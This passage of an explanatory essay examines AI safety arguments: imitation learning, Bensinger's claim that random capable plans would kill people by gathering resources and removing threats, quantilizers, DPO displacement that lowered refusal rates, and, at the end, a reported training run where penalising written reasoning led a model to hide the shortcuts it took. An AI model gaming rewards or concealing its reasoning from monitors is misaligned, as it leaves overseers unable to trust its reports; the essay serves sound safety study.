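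Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that several trained models together might approximate the set, but they are reluctant to rely on this when a failure could be catastrophic, because the models might all miss the same possibility. They also expect the method to limit how far an AI can surpass people.

Multiple wordings create another difficulty, which the paper does not discuss. Suppose two models both give a helpful answer a probability of 0.9, but one gives "begin" 0.8 and "start" 0.1, while the other gives "begin" 0.1 and "start" 0.8. The minimum for each word is 0.1, so the helpful answer keeps only 0.2, and the imitator asks for help most of the time even though both models give that answer the same high probability. Taking the minimum over meanings would preserve the full 0.9, but it would require a collapsing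 function with no errors that anyone could exploit.

This does not make a plain imitator dangerous. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced system trained only to imitate people could cause human extinction, including one based on the simplicity of optimal behaviour, and explain why they think all six fail. Their view is consistent with the theorem, because an imitator that gives a catastrophic plan a probability of $10^{-14}$ will almost certainly never carry it out. The danger in the theorem comes from training that searches for rewards and raises such small probabilities.

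### Counting plans and weighting them

Rob Bensinger makes a more pessimistic argument, about the plans themselves, in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). The April 2023 post is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. He considers a plan drawn at random from all the plans that could be written in a formal language, with weights that depend on length. We know only that the plan would achieve some technological goal far beyond human ability, such as inventing a way to run a fast emulation of a human brain on a computer. Bensinger argues that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone.

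Bensinger argues that a plan that achieves such a goal usually involves gaining knowledge and abilities that are dangerous in themselves. Whatever the goal, the plan is more likely to work if it also gathers resources and removes threats. People are potential threats, since they could build a rival system, and their bodies and everything they need to live are resources. He also argues that current machine learning is on course to produce something more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of very brilliant people, though he grants in a footnote that neither is a good approximation.

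The number of lethal plans does not settle the matter. If plan $s$ has weight $w(s)$, the share of successful plans that are lethal is

$$\frac{\sum_{s \text{ lethal and successful}} w(s)}{\sum_{s \text{ successful}} w(s)}$$

and everything depends on $w$. Suppose a million lethal plans and a thousand safe ones would achieve the goal.

| Weights | Lethal share |
|---|---|
| Every plan counts equally | 99.9% |
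| Weight halves with each bit, and lethal plans are 10 bits longer | 49% |
| Weight halves with each bit, and lethal plans are 20 bits longer | 0.1% |
| A learned model makes each safe plan a billion times as likely as each lethal one | 0.0001% |

If a plan's weight halves with each additional bit, adding arbitrary detail has little effect on the total weight of all its versions. Ten bits of such detail create 1,024 versions, each with 1/1,024 of the original weight, so the total stays the same. Lethal plans then dominate only if their essential content is short enough. Bensinger's reasons don't show that it is, because gathering resources and removing threats may help a plan succeed but may also lengthen its description. The theory of Cohen and colleagues gives the argument some support on this point, since a short program can state a goal and search for the best way to reach it.

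Commenters on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* disagreed about how it weights plans. Quintin Pope objected that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, does not pick at random among all the networks that fit the data. Another commenter added that it strongly favours simple ones. Defenders replied that the post already favours simplicity by weighting plans by length, and that randomly sampling a network's parameters also tends to produce simple functions.

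The critics reasonably replied that a preference for short plans is different from a preference for simple models of the world that then generate plans, and that the second is what matters for whether an AI's plans resemble human ones. Pope also pointed out that one can describe any source of plans as random sampling with some set of weights. Anyone who argues from random sampling to doom therefore has to say what the weights are and how they differ from those of a human learner.

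One reader asked why it isn't enough that the learning biases of networks and people differ at all. Pope replied that people's learning biases also differ from one another without making them hopelessly hostile to each other, and that training on human data gives networks somewhat human biases. Another commenter said that language models are not alien, because they are distillations of human thought. A sceptic countered that a Solomonoff inductor could learn from the same data and still represent the world very differently from a person.

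The theorem's imitator starts with the kind of length-based weights that Bensinger describes, then learns from human behaviour. The data remove most of the weight from programs that act inhumanly in familiar situations, but cannot remove it from programs that differ from people only after an unprecedented event. Human data therefore make the random-plan picture fit ordinary requests much less well than goals that no human has come close to achieving.

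"Uniformly at random" has no fixed meaning until one decides what to sample. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, 2024) examined untrained networks with random weights. Sampling the weights uniformly gave a very uneven distribution over functions, and which functions it favoured depended on components such as the activation function and normalization layers. So neural networks don't automatically favour simple functions, and one can't infer the probabilities of plans merely from the fact that a network produced them.

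If a policy is trained under a KL penalty and every successful plan earns the same reward, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each successful plan by the same factor. The lethal share of successful plans therefore stays the same as in the reference model. Suppose the lethal plans that succeed have a total reference probability of $10^{-14}$. The optimal policy is then lethal in 0.01% of its successes if the safe plans that succeed have a total of $10^{-10}$, but in 99% if they have a total of $10^{-16}$.

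The rarity of a dangerous plan is therefore reassuring only when a safe way to earn the reward is much more likely. For a task that people often do, human text contains many safe methods, so a safe plan probably is much more likely. For a task beyond any human, the reference model may assign both kinds of plan extremely low probabilities, and their ratio depends on how the model extrapolates. Nobody can measure that ratio by ordinary sampling, because neither kind of plan would turn up.

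### Choosing at random from the best plans

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which is designed to avoid strong optimization, in "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization" (2016). It ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility, then samples from the best fraction $q$ in proportion to their base probabilities. For example, $q = 0.01$ restricts it to the top 1%. With $q = 1$, it samples from the whole base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero, its choice approaches the best action that the base distribution allows.

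MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to perform them. A system asked to reduce deaths from cancer could then succeed in unusual ways, but it would be unlikely to do so by spreading another fatal disease, because people rarely do that. For the same reason, it would be unlikely to hand the job to a second AI that does maximize.

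The guarantee takes two steps to derive. Let $P_0$ be the base distribution. The actions in the top fraction have a total base probability of $q$, so rescaling them to add up to one divides each by $q$. The rest get zero. (An action on the boundary may get something in between.) So for every action $a$, and therefore for every set $M$ of harmful actions,

$$Q(a) \le \frac{P_0(a)}{q}, \qquad Q(M) = \sum_{a \in M} Q(a) \le \frac{P_0(M)}{q}$$

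With a base harm probability of 0.001 and $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer causes harm at most 10% of the time. It reaches 10% if all the harmful actions rank in the top 1%. If $q$ is 0.001 or less, the bound is 100% or more and guarantees nothing. The number of wordings doesn't change the bound, because the sum over $M$ already includes them all.

The same reasoning applies to any nonnegative cost. As MIRI puts it, the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that of the base distribution. Taylor also showed that no other method with an equally strong guarantee does better on the stated goal. If no action's probability may exceed $P_0(a)/q$, the best method gives the highest-ranking actions exactly that probability until the total reaches 1.

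A quantilizer limits rare harms much more tightly than a KL limit does. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is $\ln(1/q)$, or 4.6 nats for $q = 0.01$. The table gives the highest probability of harm each method allows.

| Base probability of harm | Quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ | KL limit of 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10% | 75% |
| $10^{-14}$, as for the twenty-step plan | $10^{-12}$ | 16% |

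A quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become relative to the reference model, while a KL limit restricts only the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and reference probabilities. A policy can therefore stay within a KL limit by leaving most of its outputs unchanged while making one terrible plan much more likely.

A simple way to get nearly the same protection is to sample 100 replies from the reference model and return the one with the highest score. The result can be harmful only if at least one of the 100 is, which has a probability of at most $100 \times 0.001$, or 10%.

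A quantilizer limits the probability of a long plan more tightly when it ranks complete plans than when it chooses one step at a time. With $q = 0.5$ and a choice among complete plans, the probability of the twenty-step plan at most doubles, to about $2 \times 10^{-14}$. If the quantilizer chooses each step separately, the probability of continuing can double at each step, from 0.2 to 0.4, and the probability of the whole plan can reach about $10^{-8}$. With $q = 0.2$ at each step, the plan can become certain. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

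The guarantee also fails if the good and bad side effects of ordinary actions are both large. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits what the designer wants into an explicit reward, which the agent sees, and an implicit reward, which it doesn't. Suppose half of the demonstrated actions have an implicit reward of +1,000 and the other half −1,000, so the average is zero. If the second half scores higher on the explicit reward, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ picks only from that half and gets −1,000 every time. Carey proves that when the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

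Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the explicit reward was misleading. In one, a simulated hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and a reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers learned by copying the best-scoring human demonstrations, so they only approximated the ones described in the theory. In all three games, they achieved more of what the designer wanted than the reinforcement learning agents did. They clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, at $q = 0.01$, but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, one of which was the only game where the guarantee applied.

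The guarantee still depends on the base distribution, and it can differ greatly between two that both seem neutral. Suppose an agent can bring about 1,000 outcomes, one of which is a catastrophe, and each of the others has 1,000 wordings. A base distribution uniform over outcomes gives the catastrophe a probability of 0.001 however many wordings it has, but one uniform over strings gives it a probability that grows with its number of wordings. The last column shows the resulting bounds for $q = 0.01$.

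| Base distribution | Base probability of catastrophe | Highest probability under the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over outcomes | 0.1% | 10% |
| Uniform over strings, catastrophe has 10 wordings | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Uniform over strings, catastrophe has a million wordings | 50% | No guarantee |

A language model's distribution is not uniform over wordings or over meanings. If the model is used to approximate human behaviour, it may give a catastrophe some probability that people would not. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ multiplies such an error by at most 100, so a probability of one in a billion becomes at most one in ten million. But if an agent makes a million such choices and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe can be as high as 9.5%.

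## What training on particular wordings does to meanings

The calculations for KL penalties and quantilizers describe the best policy for a given reward and limit. Actual training changes a model through examples, each of which is a string. In the running example, harmful compliance has a probability of 0.001 spread over a million strings. If training removed one of those strings without affecting the others, the probability of harm would fall by one billionth. Developers therefore rely on the model to generalize from one wording to the rest.

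Training on one wording partly carries over to other wordings with the same meaning. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that training on one preferred response also made responses with a similar meaning more likely. But this carryover also lets training examples interfere with each other. When training lowers the probability of one string, other strings must gain the probability it loses, and the example itself doesn't determine which ones.

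### A loss that compares two strings

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one dispreferred. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, measured against a reference model, without a separate reward model. With $y^+$ for the preferred response and $y^-$ for the dispreferred one, each pair adds a loss of

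$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The formula comes from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, for which the reward of a string is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Subtracting the rewards of two responses to the same prompt cancels $\log Z$. This makes the loss easy to compute, but it also removes the only term that involves all the other strings.

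Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.60 for one refusal and 0.30 for another, and a developer prefers the first. Both outcomes in the table make the preferred refusal 20 times as likely as the other, so they have the same DPO loss.

| | Before training | Probability stays with the pair | Probability leaves the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred refusal | 0.60 | 0.857 | 0.060 |
| Dispreferred refusal | 0.30 | 0.043 | 0.003 |
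| All other strings | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.937 |

The last column is harmless if the other strings are mostly refusals too, but if they are mostly harmful answers, the training has done the opposite of what the developer wanted.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the loss falls as intended but the probability of the preferred response also falls. They call the displacement benign if the strings that gain probability are about as good as the preferred response, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

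Their simplest experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a given statement, with one-token answers. They first trained each model to give the preferred answer, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
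|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", "sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes", and "Yes" after a space |

In the last row, the probability of the string "Yes" falls almost to zero, but the tokens that gained probability are the same word capitalized differently or with a space in front, so the probability of answering yes may hardly have changed. In the first row, the probability of the string "No" falls about as far, and part of it goes to the opposite answer. Someone who tracked only the preferred string could not tell these cases apart.

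### How "Yes" gains when "No" beats "Never"

The explanation lies in how a model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as one list of numbers and each token in its vocabulary as another, and a token's score is the inner product of the two lists. Training on a pair of single-token answers moves the text's list in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the dispreferred token's list. Razin and colleagues prove that for any other token $z$, with $W_z$ for its list,

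$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(z \mid x) = a\,\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle + c$$

where $a$ is positive and $c$ is the same for every such token. So the tokens that gain most are those that lie furthest in the direction from the dispreferred token to the preferred one.

A simplified example shows why that can favour the wrong meaning. Suppose each list is just one number on a scale from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Moving from "Never" to "No" means moving up the scale, which is also towards "Yes". If training raises the text's number by 2 and leaves the tokens' numbers unchanged, each token's score changes by twice its number.

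| Token | Position | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | +1 | 10% | 86.4% |
| "No" | −1 | 85% | 13.5% |
| "Never" | −2 | 5% | 0.1% |

"No" is now 126 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, so the loss has fallen. But the model outputs "Yes" most of the time. Real models use lists of thousands of numbers, and training changes the tokens' lists too. Still, Razin and colleagues found that the difference between two tokens' lists often has a large part unrelated to the preferred token, so tokens with other meanings can become more likely.

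For longer responses they derive a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the model's internal representations of the text before each token of the preferred response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the dispreferred response. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. The researchers tested the score by ranking the examples in a general preference dataset and training separate models on groups of 512 examples from different parts of the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more probability its preferred responses lost, and in the lowest-scoring group they gained probability. Similarity in wording, measured by edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other), did not predict displacement.

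### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The same thing can happen when developers train a model to refuse. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, and had each write two replies to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or a harmful answer, and the researchers marked refusals as preferred to harmful answers. When both replies were the same kind, a reward model picked the better one.

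After DPO on these pairs, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell similarly on prompts held back from training. A trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain these drops, because the training was meant to teach only refusal.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, as with "No" and "Never". These pairs tended to have high scores after the researchers adjusted for length. Without that adjustment, a longer dispreferred response tends to raise the score. Pairs of harmful answers also had high scores, and training on either kind of pair alone also reduced refusals.

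Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the damage and made the models refuse more often than before. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made the refusal rate fall again. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred response also prevented the drop, though it improved refusals less than filtering did. Replacing the models' own replies with human-labelled responses from a variety of models prevented the drop too.

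This is strong evidence that a falling loss does not guarantee a safer model, but it doesn't show that preference training usually makes models less safe. Both models are small and date from 2024, and the preference pairs were unusually unsuitable because most contrasted one refusal with another. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved models, which suggests that displacement is often harmless.

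### What later work found

Researchers have since explained more of the effect and found several ways to reduce it. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, attribute it to the lack of control over strings outside the training data. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a penalty that covers only the responses in the training data. If $t$ is the ratio of a response's new probability to its reference probability, each such response adds a penalty proportional to $t \log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$. The ratios can all shrink if the penalty covers only two strings, but not if it covers every string, because the probabilities must add up to one. Under the narrower penalty, the optimum gives each training response at most 37% of its reference probability, provided that some response outside the data has at least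 as high a reward, which is nearly always the case when many wordings are available.

Pipano and colleagues replace $t \log t$ with $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$, so making a training response less likely no longer reduces the penalty. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts, their method reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO. They did not test it on harmful requests.

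Training that pushes down an already rare response can also make other responses less likely. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 80%, 19% and 1%, and training lowers the last. The usual update raises each of the other tokens' scores in proportion to its current probability. After one large step, the probabilities are 88.4%, 11.4% and 0.2%, so the middle token has lost two fifths of its probability even though its score rose. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), following earlier work by Ren and Sutherland, calls this the squeezing effect and reduces the downward push on a dispreferred response once it has become very unlikely.

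Squeezing shifts probability towards the strings the model was already most likely to write, much as a low temperature does. It can therefore make either refusals or harmful answers more likely, depending on which have the most likely strings.

In newer experiments, better data and an extra loss term also seem to work. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) found that safety training Llama-3.1-8B with DPO worked better on 5,406 filtered pairs of contrasting responses than on the larger original dataset. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) added a loss term to DPO for ordinary training on the preferred responses. The probabilities of the preferred responses stayed close to their reference values while those of the dispreferred responses fell steeply, but the experiment did not include a run without the extra term for comparison.

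GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, has the same problem as DPO. In GRPO, a model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less probable. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, had small models write eight answers to each maths problem, made one update, and checked how the probability of the correct answers had changed. For some problems it barely rose, and for others it fell. In the worst cases, the answers marked wrong were nearly right, or right but in the wrong format, so making them less probable did the same to the steps they shared with correct answers.

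Removing the training against wrong answers altogether usually raised the probability of the correct answers more, but average performance was 1.3% lower than with standard GRPO. Deng and colleagues got better results by weakening that training only on the tokens that lowered the probability of correct answers. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes the same effect in models trained to use a search tool, and again finds it worse when right and wrong answers have similar representations.

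In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still called displacement a critical issue for methods like DPO. But much of this research measures whether particular preferred strings become less likely. That drop can be harmless if other wordings of the same meaning become more likely, and checking whether they do requires a judge of meaning, like the one in the refusal experiment.

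### Ten answers with one meaning

Preference training can also reduce the range of meanings in a model's answers, which Liu (2026) calls response homogenization in *The Alignment Tax*. Liu sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into a single cluster of meaning.

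That figure comes from comparing spelling, which groups two answers together if they share enough pairs of adjacent characters. A sentence encoder put all ten answers in one cluster for 79% of the questions. On 322 questions, the answers formed several clusters by spelling but only one with the encoder, as we would expect if the model varied its wording but kept its meaning.

To find out where the uniformity comes from, Liu compared models before and after tuning on the first 200 questions, using the spelling method.

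| Model | Questions with one cluster | Average clusters in ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, tuned | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.0% | 7.87 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| The same after training on example responses | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| The same after DPO as well (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |

Tuning clearly reduced variety in Qwen3-14B, but the size of the effect differs greatly between model families. Answers from a Tulu-3 model trained with DPO and further reinforcement learning formed a single cluster on only 0.5% of the questions.

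Liu attributes the collapse mainly to DPO rather than to the earlier training on example responses, but the evidence for this is weak. The rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is a difference of five questions out of 200, and the average number of clusters fell by about as much in the earlier training (0.65) as in DPO (0.62).

Raising the temperature helped only partly. In a smaller test with five answers to each of 50 questions, all five answers fell into a single cluster for 62% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3 and for 38% at 1.5. Longer answers made more difference. On 50 questions, raising the length limit from 40 to 200 tokens reduced the share with one cluster from 32% to 8%, partly because long texts are less likely to match in spelling.

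The exact percentages are weak evidence because they depend so much on the clustering method. Entailment models produced a single cluster for only 6% to 9% of the 200 questions, compared with 28.5% for the spelling method. Liu replies that strict entailment separates answers that agree on the main point but add different details, a known weakness of such models. But Hoche and colleagues found that sentence encoders can miss a changed fact, so 79% may be too high.

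The checks on the cut-off are also inconsistent. Liu reports that the share of questions with one cluster rises from 28% to 55% as the similarity required for a match rises from 0.3 to 0.5. A stricter requirement can split clusters but never merge them, so the share should fall, and either the numbers or the description of the rule must be wrong. The comparison between base and tuned Qwen3-14B is more trustworthy than any single percentage, since the same method produced both figures and the gap is large.

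A model's outputs can still vary in their tokens after they have lost variety in meaning. In the Mistral series, the average entropy of the next-token distribution fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 0.776 after DPO, so about two thirds of it remained. A tester may therefore see many different strings that all mean the same thing.

### Safer, or only harder to test

A model that concentrates its probability on one meaning is safer if that meaning is harmless and the harmful ones have become less likely. Agreement between samples doesn't show that either condition holds. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, report that in some datasets a model gave wrong answers to nearly half of the questions on which it kept repeating one meaning.

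Semantic entropy is zero in these cases, but a model's token scores still contain a weak signal. Ma and colleagues used them to reach an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance, and Liu got 0.60 from token entropy.

Ten samples can also miss a rare harmful meaning, and a narrower distribution can make the same overall risk harder to find. For example, two models might each give harmful answers to 1% of requests, where the requests are drawn from 100 equally common prompts. The first model gives a harmful answer to every prompt 1% of the time, while the second always gives a harmful answer to one prompt and never to the other 99. A tester who picks 20 prompts at random and samples ten answers to each has an 87% chance of seeing a harmful answer from the first model, but only a 20% chance with the second. Sampling more answers per prompt would raise the first chance but not the second, which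 rises only if the tester tries more prompts.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Training can also change what a model writes about its behaviour without improving the behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally penalised the model's written reasoning for shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task properly. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to the safety report, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common, and in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. As in likelihood displacement, training made certain strings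 rarer and moved probability to others that the developers did not want. But in the refusal experiment, a judge could see the change from safe to harmful by reading the model's replies. Here the unwanted behaviour continued while the written evidence of it became scarcer, so a judge that relied on the reasoning would have reported an improvement.
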